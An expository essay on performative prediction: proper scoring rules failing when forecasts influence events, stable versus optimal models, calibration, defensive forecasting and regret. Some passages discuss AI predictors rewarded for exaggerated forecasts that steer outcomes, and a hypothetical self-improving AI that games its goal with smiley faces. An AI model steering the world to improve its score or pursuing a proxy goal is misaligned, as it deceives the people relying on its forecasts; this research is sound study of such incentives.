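Suppose the forecaster knows the response function, a self-consistent forecast exists, and an employer tries to elicit it by paying for a low Brier loss. As the earlier calculation showed, this payment makes honesty the best policy when the forecast has no effect on the event. A scoring rule with that property is called *proper*. The property depends on an assumption John McCarthy stated in 1956, that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) observes that most later work on scoring rules also makes this assumption.

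Suppose a website publishes a forecast p of the chance that a theater's fundraising appeal will reach its target. Donors like to back a likely success, so the actual chance is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p. The self-consistent forecast solves p = 0.3 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.75. The table splits the expected Brier loss into the same two parts as before, the squared error (p − f(p))² and the remaining loss f(p)(1 − f(p)).

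| Forecast | Chance of success | Squared error | Remaining loss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast of 0.75 has no error, but the result is still quite uncertain. A forecast of certain success is false, because the appeal still fails one time in ten after the announcement. But that forecast attracts enough donors to make the result easier to predict, which lowers the expected loss to 0.10. A scoring rule that rewards honest weather forecasts can therefore reward an exaggerated forecast of the appeal.

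Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how general this problem is. They were interested in AI systems that only make predictions, which developers might train with a proper scoring rule, but their results apply equally to human experts. They assumed that the expert knows *f*, the person paying does not, and the expert reports whichever prediction has the best expected score.

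They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function with that forecast as its only fixed point for which some other report scores better. The response function can even be mild, meaning that any change in the forecast changes the event's probability by a smaller amount. They also show that such cases are typical. Under fairly weak conditions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, there is zero probability that the best report is a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

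We can see why from the Brier loss, whose expected value simplifies to p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p). Writing f′(p) for the slope of the response function, a small increase in *p* changes this loss at the rate

2(p − f(p)) − f′(p)(2p − 1).

At a self-consistent forecast, the first term is zero because a tiny error adds almost nothing to the loss. The second term is zero only if the forecast is exactly 1/2 or the response is flat at that point. Otherwise the forecaster can lower the loss by moving away from the self-consistent forecast. In the theater example, the loss changes at a rate of −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3 when the forecast is 0.75, so it falls as the forecast rises.

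If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, this rate must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

The error equals the slope times the distance of the forecast from 1/2. If donors respond more weakly, with f(p) = 0.5 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.625, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.667, which makes the actual chance 0.633. The exaggeration is small because the forecast has little influence and is close to 1/2. With f(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, every forecast has an expected loss of 0.25, so Brier loss gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the honest answer of 0.5. When a straight-line response has a slope above 0.5, as in the theater example, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 1.

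Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar bound for other scoring rules and for any number of outcomes. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the five reported probabilities and the five actual ones averaged 0.10. These are toy worlds, so we can't tell from this figure how large the distortion would be for a real forecaster.

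If there are two outcomes and the employer knows a limit on the slope of the response, a scoring rule can make the best report as close to the truth as the employer likes. It does this by penalizing errors heavily compared with what the forecaster gains by making the event more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast. If the slope is at most 0.6 and the employer will accept an error of 0.01, such a rule penalizes the same small misreport about 22,000 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this kind of accuracy has very uneven stakes. An expert might stand to lose a fortune at one forecast and pennies at another, and an AI system trained this way might learn to be accurate only where the stakes are high.

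This remedy fails with three or more outcomes. For any limit on how strongly the true probabilities respond to the forecast, some error remains possible under every proper scoring rule. When the response is weak, the possible error is at least proportional to that limit. The proof constructs a response in which shifting the forecast in one direction moves the true probabilities in a different direction, which raises the score.

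Other ways of paying the forecaster may still work. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the world. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the chance f(p) fixed while choosing the best report for it, then repeating with the chance that report produces. Similarly, in a prediction market where each trader can barely move the price, traders have little to gain by trying to influence the event, and the equilibrium price is close to a self-consistent forecast.

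### Models that change their own data

Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. A model trained on past data makes predictions about many people, and those predictions change the data its developers will use to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

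"Performative Prediction" uses D(θ) for the distribution of the data once people have reacted to a model with settings θ. That model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ). It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. For a single forecast under Brier loss, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. In the theater example, 0.75 is stable and 1 is optimal.

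The optimal forecast looks wrong when judged by the results it produces. After repeated forecasts of 1, the theater's records would show a success rate of 0.9, and on those records a forecast of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.09 instead of 0.10. But announcing 0.9 would lower the chance of success to 0.84 and raise the loss to 0.138. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares this situation to a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move before the other responds, and so should consider that response when choosing.

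Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce the loss. *Learning* fits the data as they are, and *steering* changes the data to make them easier to predict. If the theater's forecaster switches from 0.75 to 1, the fit to the old data gets worse, and the loss rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Steering the success rate from 0.75 to 0.9 then cuts the loss from 0.25 to 0.10.

They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the owner of a stable model never finds a reason to doubt it in the data it produces. Those data can confirm that the model is stable but generally not that it is optimal, since they don't show how people would have reacted to a different model.

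Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data. If the model is a single forecast judged by Brier loss, the best fit is the frequency that the previous forecast *p* produced, so each new forecast is f(p). The table shows retraining under three response functions, each starting from a forecast of 0.2, and assumes enough data in each round to measure the frequency exactly.

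| Retraining round | f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p | f(p) = 1 − p | Threshold adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the first column, each round of retraining moves the forecast 40% of the remaining distance to 0.75. In the second, the self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but retraining moves the forecast back and forth across it forever. In the third, no self-consistent forecast exists.

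Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence, which uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the model changes. If the model's settings move by a distance *d*, the distribution moves by at most ε*d*. They measure the second distance by how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
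- The *curvature* γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upward around the best model. With a strongly curved loss, a small change in the data moves the best model only a little.
- The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast under Brier loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the largest absolute slope of the response function, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The theater's slope is 0.6, so retraining converges, and each round shrinks the remaining distance to 0.6 of its previous value. The slope of 1 − p has absolute value 1, so it narrowly fails the condition and the guarantee does not apply.

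Every part of the condition is needed. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Without curvature, it can fail even when the sensitivity is tiny. In their example, a model is a number between −1 and 1. Deploying model θ produces the outcome εθ, and the loss of a new model θ′ is a constant times εθθ′. The only stable model is 0, but if retraining starts from a slightly positive θ, the next model is −1, the one after that is 1, and retraining keeps alternating between the two.

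The condition guarantees that full retraining succeeds, but a more cautious method can succeed where full retraining fails. With f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who moves only a quarter of the way toward the latest frequency goes from 0.2 to 0.35, 0.425 and 0.4625, approaching 0.5. Against the threshold adversary, small steps like these keep the forecast near 1/2, but it never settles.

Finding a stable model is most useful if it is also nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where *L* limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. For a single forecast under Brier loss, *L* is 2, so the bound is twice the slope. With a slope of 0.05, the stable and optimal forecasts differ by at most 0.1. With the theater's slope of 0.6, they differ by 0.25, but the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities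 can't differ by more than 1. The bound is therefore useful mainly when people react weakly to forecasts.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, look for optimal models directly, since stable ones can be far from optimal. This is harder because a loss that curves upward on fixed data can curve downward once the data depend on the model. In the theater example, the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.2p², which is highest when the forecast p is 0 and falls as p rises to 1. The three researchers identify conditions that prevent this reversal and give methods for finding the optimum when those conditions hold.

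In 2025, Perdomo returned to Morgenstern's question and proved that a forecaster who may choose at random among several forecasts can match the outcomes on average, even when the response function jumps (the next section covers such long-run guarantees). But he also shows that forecasts can pass this test and still be as inaccurate as possible by another measure. Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the chance p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is self-consistent, but a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it can be right on average. The expected Brier loss is then about 0.25, practically the highest that any forecast could produce here. Always announcing 0 would make the chance 0.01 and the expected loss only 0.01.

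### Choosing among several self-consistent forecasts

Some response functions touch the diagonal more than once. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. The bank will probably survive if the newspaper publishes 0.1 and probably fail if it publishes 0.9, and the newspaper is equally honest either way. Requiring a forecast to be right after it is announced does not determine which forecast to publish, and whoever chooses the forecast also chooses what is likely to happen to the bank.

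A scoring rule can determine this choice without anyone intending it. Brier loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6, so it gives the forecaster a reason to avoid the middle forecast but no reason to prefer survival or collapse. The exponential rules that keep a forecaster honest about two outcomes instead give the highest expected score to the self-consistent forecast at one end of the range. If the employer applies such a rule to the probability of a run, so that the stakes rise with that probability, the forecaster does best with a forecast near 0.9. If the employer applies the same rule to the probability of survival, the forecaster does best with a forecast near 0.1.

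One reply is to use such forecasters only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and it is desirable. There can be at most one if the slope of the response function is always below 1 in absolute value. But the slope is likely to be steep in bank runs, because each depositor has a reason to follow the others. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone follows the crowd, a fully believed public forecast can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible. The people who most need to know whether a run is coming may therefore be asking for a forecast that will itself determine whether one happens.

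Oesterheld and colleagues also propose training methods that search for stable forecasts without ranking them. The forecast a method reaches depends on where it starts, and the forecaster has no incentive to prefer a particular outcome. This could be an advantage for an AI system whose goals its developers don't fully trust. But a small error in the first forecast could decide whether the bank fails. If retraining starts from 0.55, the next forecast is 0.54 and later ones fall toward 0.1, whereas if it starts from 0.65, the next is 0.66 and later ones rise toward 0.9.

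Another approach, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke discussed in 2017, is to ask how likely the event would be if no one saw the forecast. That question has a single answer, and the forecaster can't gain by influencing the event. But publishing the answer may make it false. If the chance of a run would be 0.3 with no forecast, publishing 0.3 in the newspaper would lower it to about 0.25.

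The newspaper could instead admit that it is choosing an outcome and choose the best of the three. Publishing 0.1 would be honest and would leave the bank safer than either of the other two forecasts. Preferring an outcome is harmless here as long as the newspaper puts honesty first. If it cared only about preventing a run, it would publish about 0.01, which would lower the actual chance to 0.08, eight times the published number.

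## The adversarial view: guarantees against any opponent

A forecaster has to know how people will respond to a forecast to make it self-consistent, and even that knowledge doesn't help against the threshold adversary. The adversarial view makes no assumptions about where outcomes come from. The forecaster chooses a way to judge a long record of forecasts, then looks for a forecasting rule that produces a good record even if an opponent picks the outcomes to spoil it.

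A forecasting rule can only provide guarantees about the record as a whole, because no rule can ensure that each forecast will be close to its outcome. What the forecaster can guarantee depends on how much the opponent knows when choosing an outcome.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number the forecaster uses. Let n(p) be the number of rounds with a forecast of *p*, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the event happened. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, use the standard measure of calibration error, which is the sum of

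|m(p) − p × n(p)|

over all the forecasts used. If it rained on 18 of the 50 days with a forecast of 0.3, those days add |18 − 15| = 3 to the error. The forecaster is calibrated in the long run if the error divided by the number of rounds, *T*, tends to zero. The forecasts usually come from a fixed list, such as whole percentages, because a number that appears only once can't match a frequency.

A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day for the first half of a period and never in the second half. Someone who forecasts a 1/2 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who forecasts 1 in the first half and 0 in the second.

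In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that Bayesians must expect to be calibrated. Given the past, a Bayesian's own expected value for "outcome minus forecast" is zero every day. By a version of the law of large numbers, the Bayesian is then certain that these errors will average out over the days with a forecast of 0.3, even if one day's weather depends on another's. The same applies to any selection of days that uses only past information, such as the days that follow rain. Dawid saw this as a problem for Bayesian theory, because it does not let forecasters admit that their forecasts might be badly calibrated forever.

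By Dawid's theorem, Bayesians expect their forecasts to be calibrated, but the forecasts may turn out not to be. A *self-calibrating* prior would give calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no such prior exists.

The threshold adversary shows why this holds for every deterministic forecasting rule, Bayesian or not. Every forecast against him misses by at least 1/2, and all the misses for a given forecast value are in the same direction, so they can't cancel. The calibration error after T rounds is therefore at least T/2. Laplace's rule, for instance, has an error of 3.34 after the six rounds shown earlier.

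This doesn't contradict Dawid, because the forecaster gave the opponent's infinite sequence a probability of zero. The opponent also doesn't need to react quickly, since he can prepare the whole sequence in advance, as in Putnam's argument.

### Randomizing between neighboring forecasts

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around Oakes's result with a forecaster that chooses each forecast partly at random. The opponent may know the forecasting rule, the full history and the odds of each possible forecast in the coming round, but must fix the outcome without seeing which forecast the draw has selected.

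A simple method of this kind randomizes between two neighboring numbers. Suppose the forecaster uses only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a running error for each number. The error is the number of events that happened when the forecaster announced that number, minus the number expected from those forecasts. The error at 0 can never be negative, because a forecast of 0 predicts no events, and the error at 1 can never be positive, because a forecast of 1 predicts an event every time. So either some number has an error of exactly zero, and the forecaster announces it, or a number with a positive error sits just below one with a negative error, and the forecaster randomizes between them.

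Suppose the running error is +3 at 0.4 and −1 at 0.5. The forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4, so that the number with the larger error gets the smaller probability. The sum of the squared running errors then rises by 0.43 on average if the event happens and by 0.38 if it doesn't. The opponent's choice makes little difference because an outcome that worsens one number's record improves its neighbor's. If the opponent could see the draw before choosing, he would make the event happen after 0.4 and prevent it after 0.5, and the sum would rise by 1.93 on average.

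The remaining error depends partly on the gap between neighboring values on the list, so the forecaster can make the long-run error per round as small as they like by using a list with smaller gaps.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a shorter proof that reverses the order of play. Suppose the opponent had to reveal first how he will choose outcomes, including the odds if he randomizes. The forecaster could calculate the event's chance in each round and announce the nearest number on the list, which would make him calibrated up to the rounding. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, neither side benefits from hearing the other's randomized strategy first. So some randomized forecasting rule does equally well when the forecaster has to reveal it first. The proof shows that such a rule exists but doesn't construct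 it.

The theorem is less comforting for people who use calibration to tell good forecasters from bad ones, because the rule works without any knowledge of the weather. Stricter tests can be passed this way too, such as checking calibration separately on even days or on days after rain. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a randomized forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks at once, and the list can include every check that a computer can carry out.

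Sandroni went further and considered any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and, with high probability, passes a forecaster who knows the true chances. For every such test, there is a randomized rule that lets a forecaster who knows nothing pass with the same high probability, whatever the outcomes. Foster and Vohra point out that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

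### How fast the error can shrink

The classical method guarantees an expected calibration error of order T^(2/3), which comes from balancing two sources of error. With *k* numbers on the list, rounding contributes about T/k. Chance contributes about √(kT), because each of the *k* numbers is used about T/k times and misses its expected count by about √(T/k) events. The two are equal when *k* is T^(1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means about 100 numbers and an error of about 10,000 events, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constant factors.

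Nobody improved on this for two decades, and the best known lower limit was √T, the error that arises by chance when the outcomes are fair coin tosses. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, raised the lower limit to T^0.528 by studying a board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other puts a plus or a minus in it. The second player may also erase minuses to the left of that cell and pluses to its right, and tries to leave as few signs as possible.

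Each cell represents a probability, and a plus means that more events have happened at that forecast than it implied. Suppose too many events have happened on days forecast at 0.4. Later, when the true chance is only 0.3, the forecaster can announce 0.4 anyway and let the shortage of events cancel the old surplus. This is why a sign placed to the left of a plus can erase it. The opponent tries to pick chances in an order that maximizes the number of errors the forecaster can't cancel.

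Dagan and colleagues changed the game so that the first player could point again to emptied cells. They used this version to prove that forecasters can beat T^(2/3), though they did not say by how much. They also raised the lower limit to T^0.54389, using an opponent who ignores the forecasts.

Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit improvement, T^0.662942288. Ignoring constants again, a million rounds would give an error of about 9,500 instead of 10,000, while the lower limit is about 1,800, so most of the gap is still open. Their proof relies on the minimax theorem and doesn't provide an efficient method. They credit Zhang with an efficient method that beats T^(2/3) by an unspecified amount.

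### Smooth calibration

The standard measure of calibration error treats 0.499 and 0.501 as unrelated forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) shows how fragile this makes the measure. If half of T outcomes are events and every forecast is 1/2, the error is zero. If each forecast is then changed by a different tiny amount, every number appears only once and the error jumps to about T/2, although nobody using the forecasts would notice a difference.

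*Smooth calibration* groups nearby forecasts together. Write *x*ₜ for the outcome in round *t* and *p*ₜ for the forecast, and let w(p) be a weight between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than *p* does. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of

Σ w(*p*ₜ)(*x*ₜ − *p*ₜ)

that any such weighting can produce. A weighting can pick out the forecasts near 0.3, but it can't separate 0.499 from 0.501.

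With this measure, the forecaster doesn't have to randomize. Foster and Sergiu Hart proved in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018) that a deterministic rule can achieve smooth calibration on every sequence. The guarantee holds even if the forecasts are "leaky", meaning that the opponent hears each one before choosing the outcome. An opponent who knows the rule learns nothing new from hearing the forecast, because he can already work it out from the history.

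The threshold adversary shows how the forecaster manages this. Suppose the forecasts settle into a pattern of 0.499, after which the event happens, and 0.501, after which it doesn't. The errors are +0.501 and −0.501. Any smooth weighting gives them almost the same weight, so they cancel, and even Laplace's rule passes against this opponent.

Whether this is good enough depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who slightly adjusts an investment as the probability changes will do about as well as if the forecasts accurately described a fair coin. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one.

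The error also shrinks faster. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic rule from 2025, by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, that works on every sequence. After *T* rounds, changing its forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 rounds, that total is at most 201, or about 0.02 per forecast.

Ji and Gu proved that no forecasting rule can guarantee a smooth calibration error of lower order than √T. Their opponent tosses a biased coin, because with a fair one the forecaster could cancel bad luck by shading later forecasts slightly. If more events have happened than the forecasts implied, the opponent makes the next event more likely. The forecaster can then bring the total back into line only by announcing a number that is clearly too high, and a suitable weighting reveals that error. If the total error still reaches √T/3, the opponent stops tossing coins and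 repeats whichever outcome keeps that error from shrinking.

### Defensive forecasting

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced a method in 2005 that makes it easier to see why continuity can replace randomizing. Imagine a skeptic who bets against the forecaster in every round. Before hearing the forecast, the skeptic announces a betting rule S(p), the number of tickets they will buy if the forecast is *p*. Each ticket costs *p* dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. A negative number means that the skeptic sells tickets at that price. The skeptic's gain is

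S(p) × (x − p),

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The betting rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the price never causes a jump in the number of tickets.

The forecaster then looks at the rule and chooses *p* as follows:

- If S(1) is zero or positive, announce 1. The skeptic is paying the full dollar for tickets that can never pay more than a dollar.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, announce 0. The skeptic is giving away tickets for nothing.
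- Otherwise, S(p) is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Announce a number where S(p) = 0, and the skeptic buys and sells nothing.

In each case the skeptic cannot gain, whether or not the event happens. This holds even if an opponent chooses the outcome after hearing the forecast. The same argument showed why a continuous response function has a self-consistent forecast, but here only the bets have to be continuous. The world's response can jump as the forecast changes.

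A skeptic who knew about the threshold adversary would want to buy a ticket at any price below 1/2 and sell one at any price from 1/2 upward. That rule has a jump, so the skeptic must use a continuous approximation, such as one that shifts from buying to selling between 0.49 and 0.51. The forecaster announces the price in that range at which the skeptic neither buys nor sells. The forecast will still be wrong by about 1/2, but the skeptic will make no money from the error.

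Turning this into a forecasting method requires a skeptic whose failure to get rich guarantees something useful. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) builds S from the forecaster's past errors. For a candidate forecast *p*, S(p) adds up those errors, giving more weight to errors at similar forecasts. If events have happened more often than predicted after forecasts near *p*, then S(p) is positive, as it would be for a skeptic who expected that mistake to continue. The forecaster follows the same three steps, and a computer can find the zero by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

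The simplest case shows where the guarantee comes from. Let *E* be the sum of all past errors, *x* − *p*, with no weights. The next round changes E² to

E² + 2E(x − p) + (x − p)².

The forecaster sets *p* to 1 if *E* is positive and to 0 otherwise, so the middle term can't be positive. Each round then adds at most 1 to E². After *T* rounds, *E* is therefore at most √T in size, and the average forecast is within 1/√T of the frequency of the event.

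This rule is very crude. If the first forecast is 0, every later forecast repeats the previous outcome, and Perdomo and Recht note that the average forecast is then within 1/T of the frequency of 1s. But the threshold adversary responds to forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 with outcomes of 1, 0, 1, 0. The average forecast matches the frequency exactly, even though every forecast is as wrong as possible, with a Brier loss of 1. The method guarantees only the property the forecaster chose, which here was a correct average.

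Requiring more of the forecasts makes them behave better. Suppose the forecaster starts at 1/2 and weights each past error by one minus the distance between that past forecast and the candidate forecast. Against the threshold adversary, the first eight forecasts are 0.50, 0, 0.50, 0.25, 0.58, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.40, closing in on 1/2 from both sides. The forecaster has not worked out what the adversary is doing. Perdomo and Recht stress that these forecasts correct past mistakes and need not contain any insight into the future. When the method succeeds, the outcomes resemble, on the chosen tests, tosses of coins with exactly the announced chances.

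### Prices for sentences about their own price

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, uses the same device to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. In its imaginary market, a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the day's price is the probability assigned to it. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs, and each submits a continuous rule for how much to buy or sell at any price. The market then uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. As a result, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

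A method that goes back to Kurt Gödel lets a sentence refer to its own price. For each day *n*, we can write a sentence that says "on day *n*, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents." A share is worth $1 if the price that day is 40 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing if the price is 60 cents, because it is then false. The sentence behaves exactly like the threshold adversary, even though no opponent is choosing the outcome.

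Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 50 cents as *n* grows. If the price kept returning to 45 cents, a trader could buy a share each time and collect a dollar. If it kept returning to 55 cents, another trader could sell shares that turn out to be worthless. Traders can't exploit prices very near 50 cents this way, because the amount they buy or sell must vary continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49.99 cents must buy almost as much at 50.01 cents, where the share pays nothing.

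On day *n*, no price can be correct. On later days, anyone can look up the old price, and the market can move the share's price toward its true value without changing that value. A forecaster who keeps a private credence after announcing a number is in the same position as the market on those later days.

### Regret

Another way to judge a record is to compare it with what other rules would have scored. The forecaster's *regret* is their total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in a comparison class. The class might contain every constant forecast or the advice of a thousand experts.

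Jacob Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) gives the example of someone who bets on horses after watching other people bet. After enough races, this bettor can be almost sure of having done nearly as well as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them and their bets are related in complicated ways. To do this, the bettor gives each of the others a weight, reduces it each time that person loses, and copies someone chosen at random in proportion to the weights.

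If each round's loss is between 0 and 1 and there are *n* people to copy, a standard version of this method has an expected regret per round of at most

√(ln n / 2T),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because the number of people enters only through its logarithm, a crowd of a billion costs surprisingly little. The limit is about 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.03 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, as long as the opponent can't see whom the bettor is about to copy.

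One reader of the essay used two horses to explain why the random choice matters. One expert always backs horse A, the other always backs horse B, and the horses take turns winning. A bettor who copies the expert with more wins, and flips a coin when they are tied, is right only 25% of the time, because whichever expert is ahead is always wrong about the next race. Randomly choosing which expert to copy, with weights that halve after each mistake, raises this to about 42%. Smaller penalties bring it close to the experts' 50%.

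With Brier loss, a forecaster can announce a weighted average of the experts' numbers and doesn't need to choose at random. With n experts, total regret then never exceeds 2 ln n, however long the forecasting goes on. For a billion experts, that limit is about 41. It holds even against an opponent who hears each forecast before choosing the outcome.

These guarantees are only of doing nearly as well as the best rule in the class, which may itself do badly. Another reader pointed out that the class can't include every rule. If a yes-or-no question is asked *T* times and the class contains all 2ᵀ possible sequences of answers, the upper bound on regret per round is √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 one would lose by guessing. Steinhardt agreed that one has to assume some structure to make progress.

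### When other forecasts would have changed the outcomes

The comparison behind regret also makes little sense if outcomes respond to forecasts, because it scores other rules on the outcomes that followed the actual forecasts. Suppose someone announces 0.6 every day to the threshold adversary. The event never happens, and the Brier loss is 0.36 a day. A constant forecast of 0 would have no loss on those outcomes, so the regret is also 0.36 a day. But if the forecaster had announced 0 every day, the event would have happened every day, for a loss of 1 a day.

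Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a different comparison in 2012, called *policy regret*. It is the forecaster's total loss minus what the loss would have been had the forecaster followed the best fixed rule from the start, with the opponent responding to that rule. Against the threshold adversary, the best constant forecast is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25, so announcing 0.6 has a policy regret of 0.11 a day. In the theater's fundraising example, a constant forecast of 0.75 has no ordinary regret in the long run, because it fits the record it produces. It does have policy regret, because announcing 1 would have led to a lower loss.

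The difference can be enormous. Suppose someone plays Newcomb's problem 100 times against a predictor who expects one box in the first round and afterwards expects each choice to match the previous one. A player who always takes both boxes receives $1,001,000 in the first round and $1,000 in each of the others, for a total of $1,100,000. If we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking only the closed box every time would have brought in $1,000,000, so by that measure the player has nothing to regret. But someone who took only the closed box every time would have found it full every time and left with $100 million. The policy regret of always taking both is therefore $98.9 million.

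A learning method that guarantees vanishing regret per round will therefore end up taking both boxes almost every time. With the contents held fixed, each choice of one box costs $1,000, and the guarantee doesn't allow that loss to recur in a fixed fraction of rounds. Because $1,000 is small compared with the million at stake, the limit given above would let a player take one box for about 350,000 rounds before breaking the guarantee.

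Policy regret is harder to control. Arora, Dekel and Tewari studied players who learn only the result of the option they chose, and proved that no method can guarantee that policy regret per round shrinks toward zero against an opponent with unlimited memory. Such an opponent could reward or punish the player forever based on the first move, and the player would find out too late to change it. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent moves, a player can keep policy regret low by sticking with each option for a block of rounds. Most of the results in a block then show how the opponent responds to someone who always chooses that option.

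### An argument about what the guarantees are worth

Steinhardt presented regret bounds as an answer to the claim that non-Bayesian methods must assume i.i.d. data or a correct model. His essay led to a long exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied that Bayesianism is a "background epistemology", not a set of algorithms. Yudkowsky argued that if a method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He would give up this view only if a Bayesian with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge still got the wrong answer.

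Yudkowsky also doubted that a guarantee based on past performance could protect anyone from a sudden change. He asked how Steinhardt's favorite algorithm would handle a self-improving AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy. The AI's record would look excellent until it became powerful enough and covered the universe with tiny smiley faces instead.

Steinhardt suggested giving the AI the option of asking its programmers, at a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. The penalty would be low enough to make asking worthwhile whenever the AI was seriously uncertain, but would eventually encourage it to act alone. He admitted this was only a sketch, but thought it no vaguer than Yudkowsky's proposal, a Bayesian AI that asks about ambiguities in what its programmers want. He also doubted that the problem would arise, because he expected any agent with roughly human intelligence to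 cope with changes of context. Another reader objected that humans often make mistakes when the context changes.

Yudkowsky's example is a serious problem for ordinary regret bounds. These bounds average over many rounds, so they allow one catastrophic round, and they compare rules on a fixed set of outcomes even though a different earlier choice might have prevented the catastrophe. But the threshold adversary is also a problem for Yudkowsky's standard, because a Bayesian who announces their credences can't have the "well-calibrated prior knowledge" he asks for, and can only explain afterward, in private, what went wrong.

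A blogger who replied to the essay objected that none of this is statistics. The blogger argued that a betting problem with an all-knowing opponent has no unknown probability distribution to estimate, so it belongs to game theory, and solving it is no more a success for frequentist statistics than solving an equation in physics would be. The objection is partly about a label, since Steinhardt had said at the start that he would use "frequentist" for everything non-Bayesian, and it does not affect the theorems.

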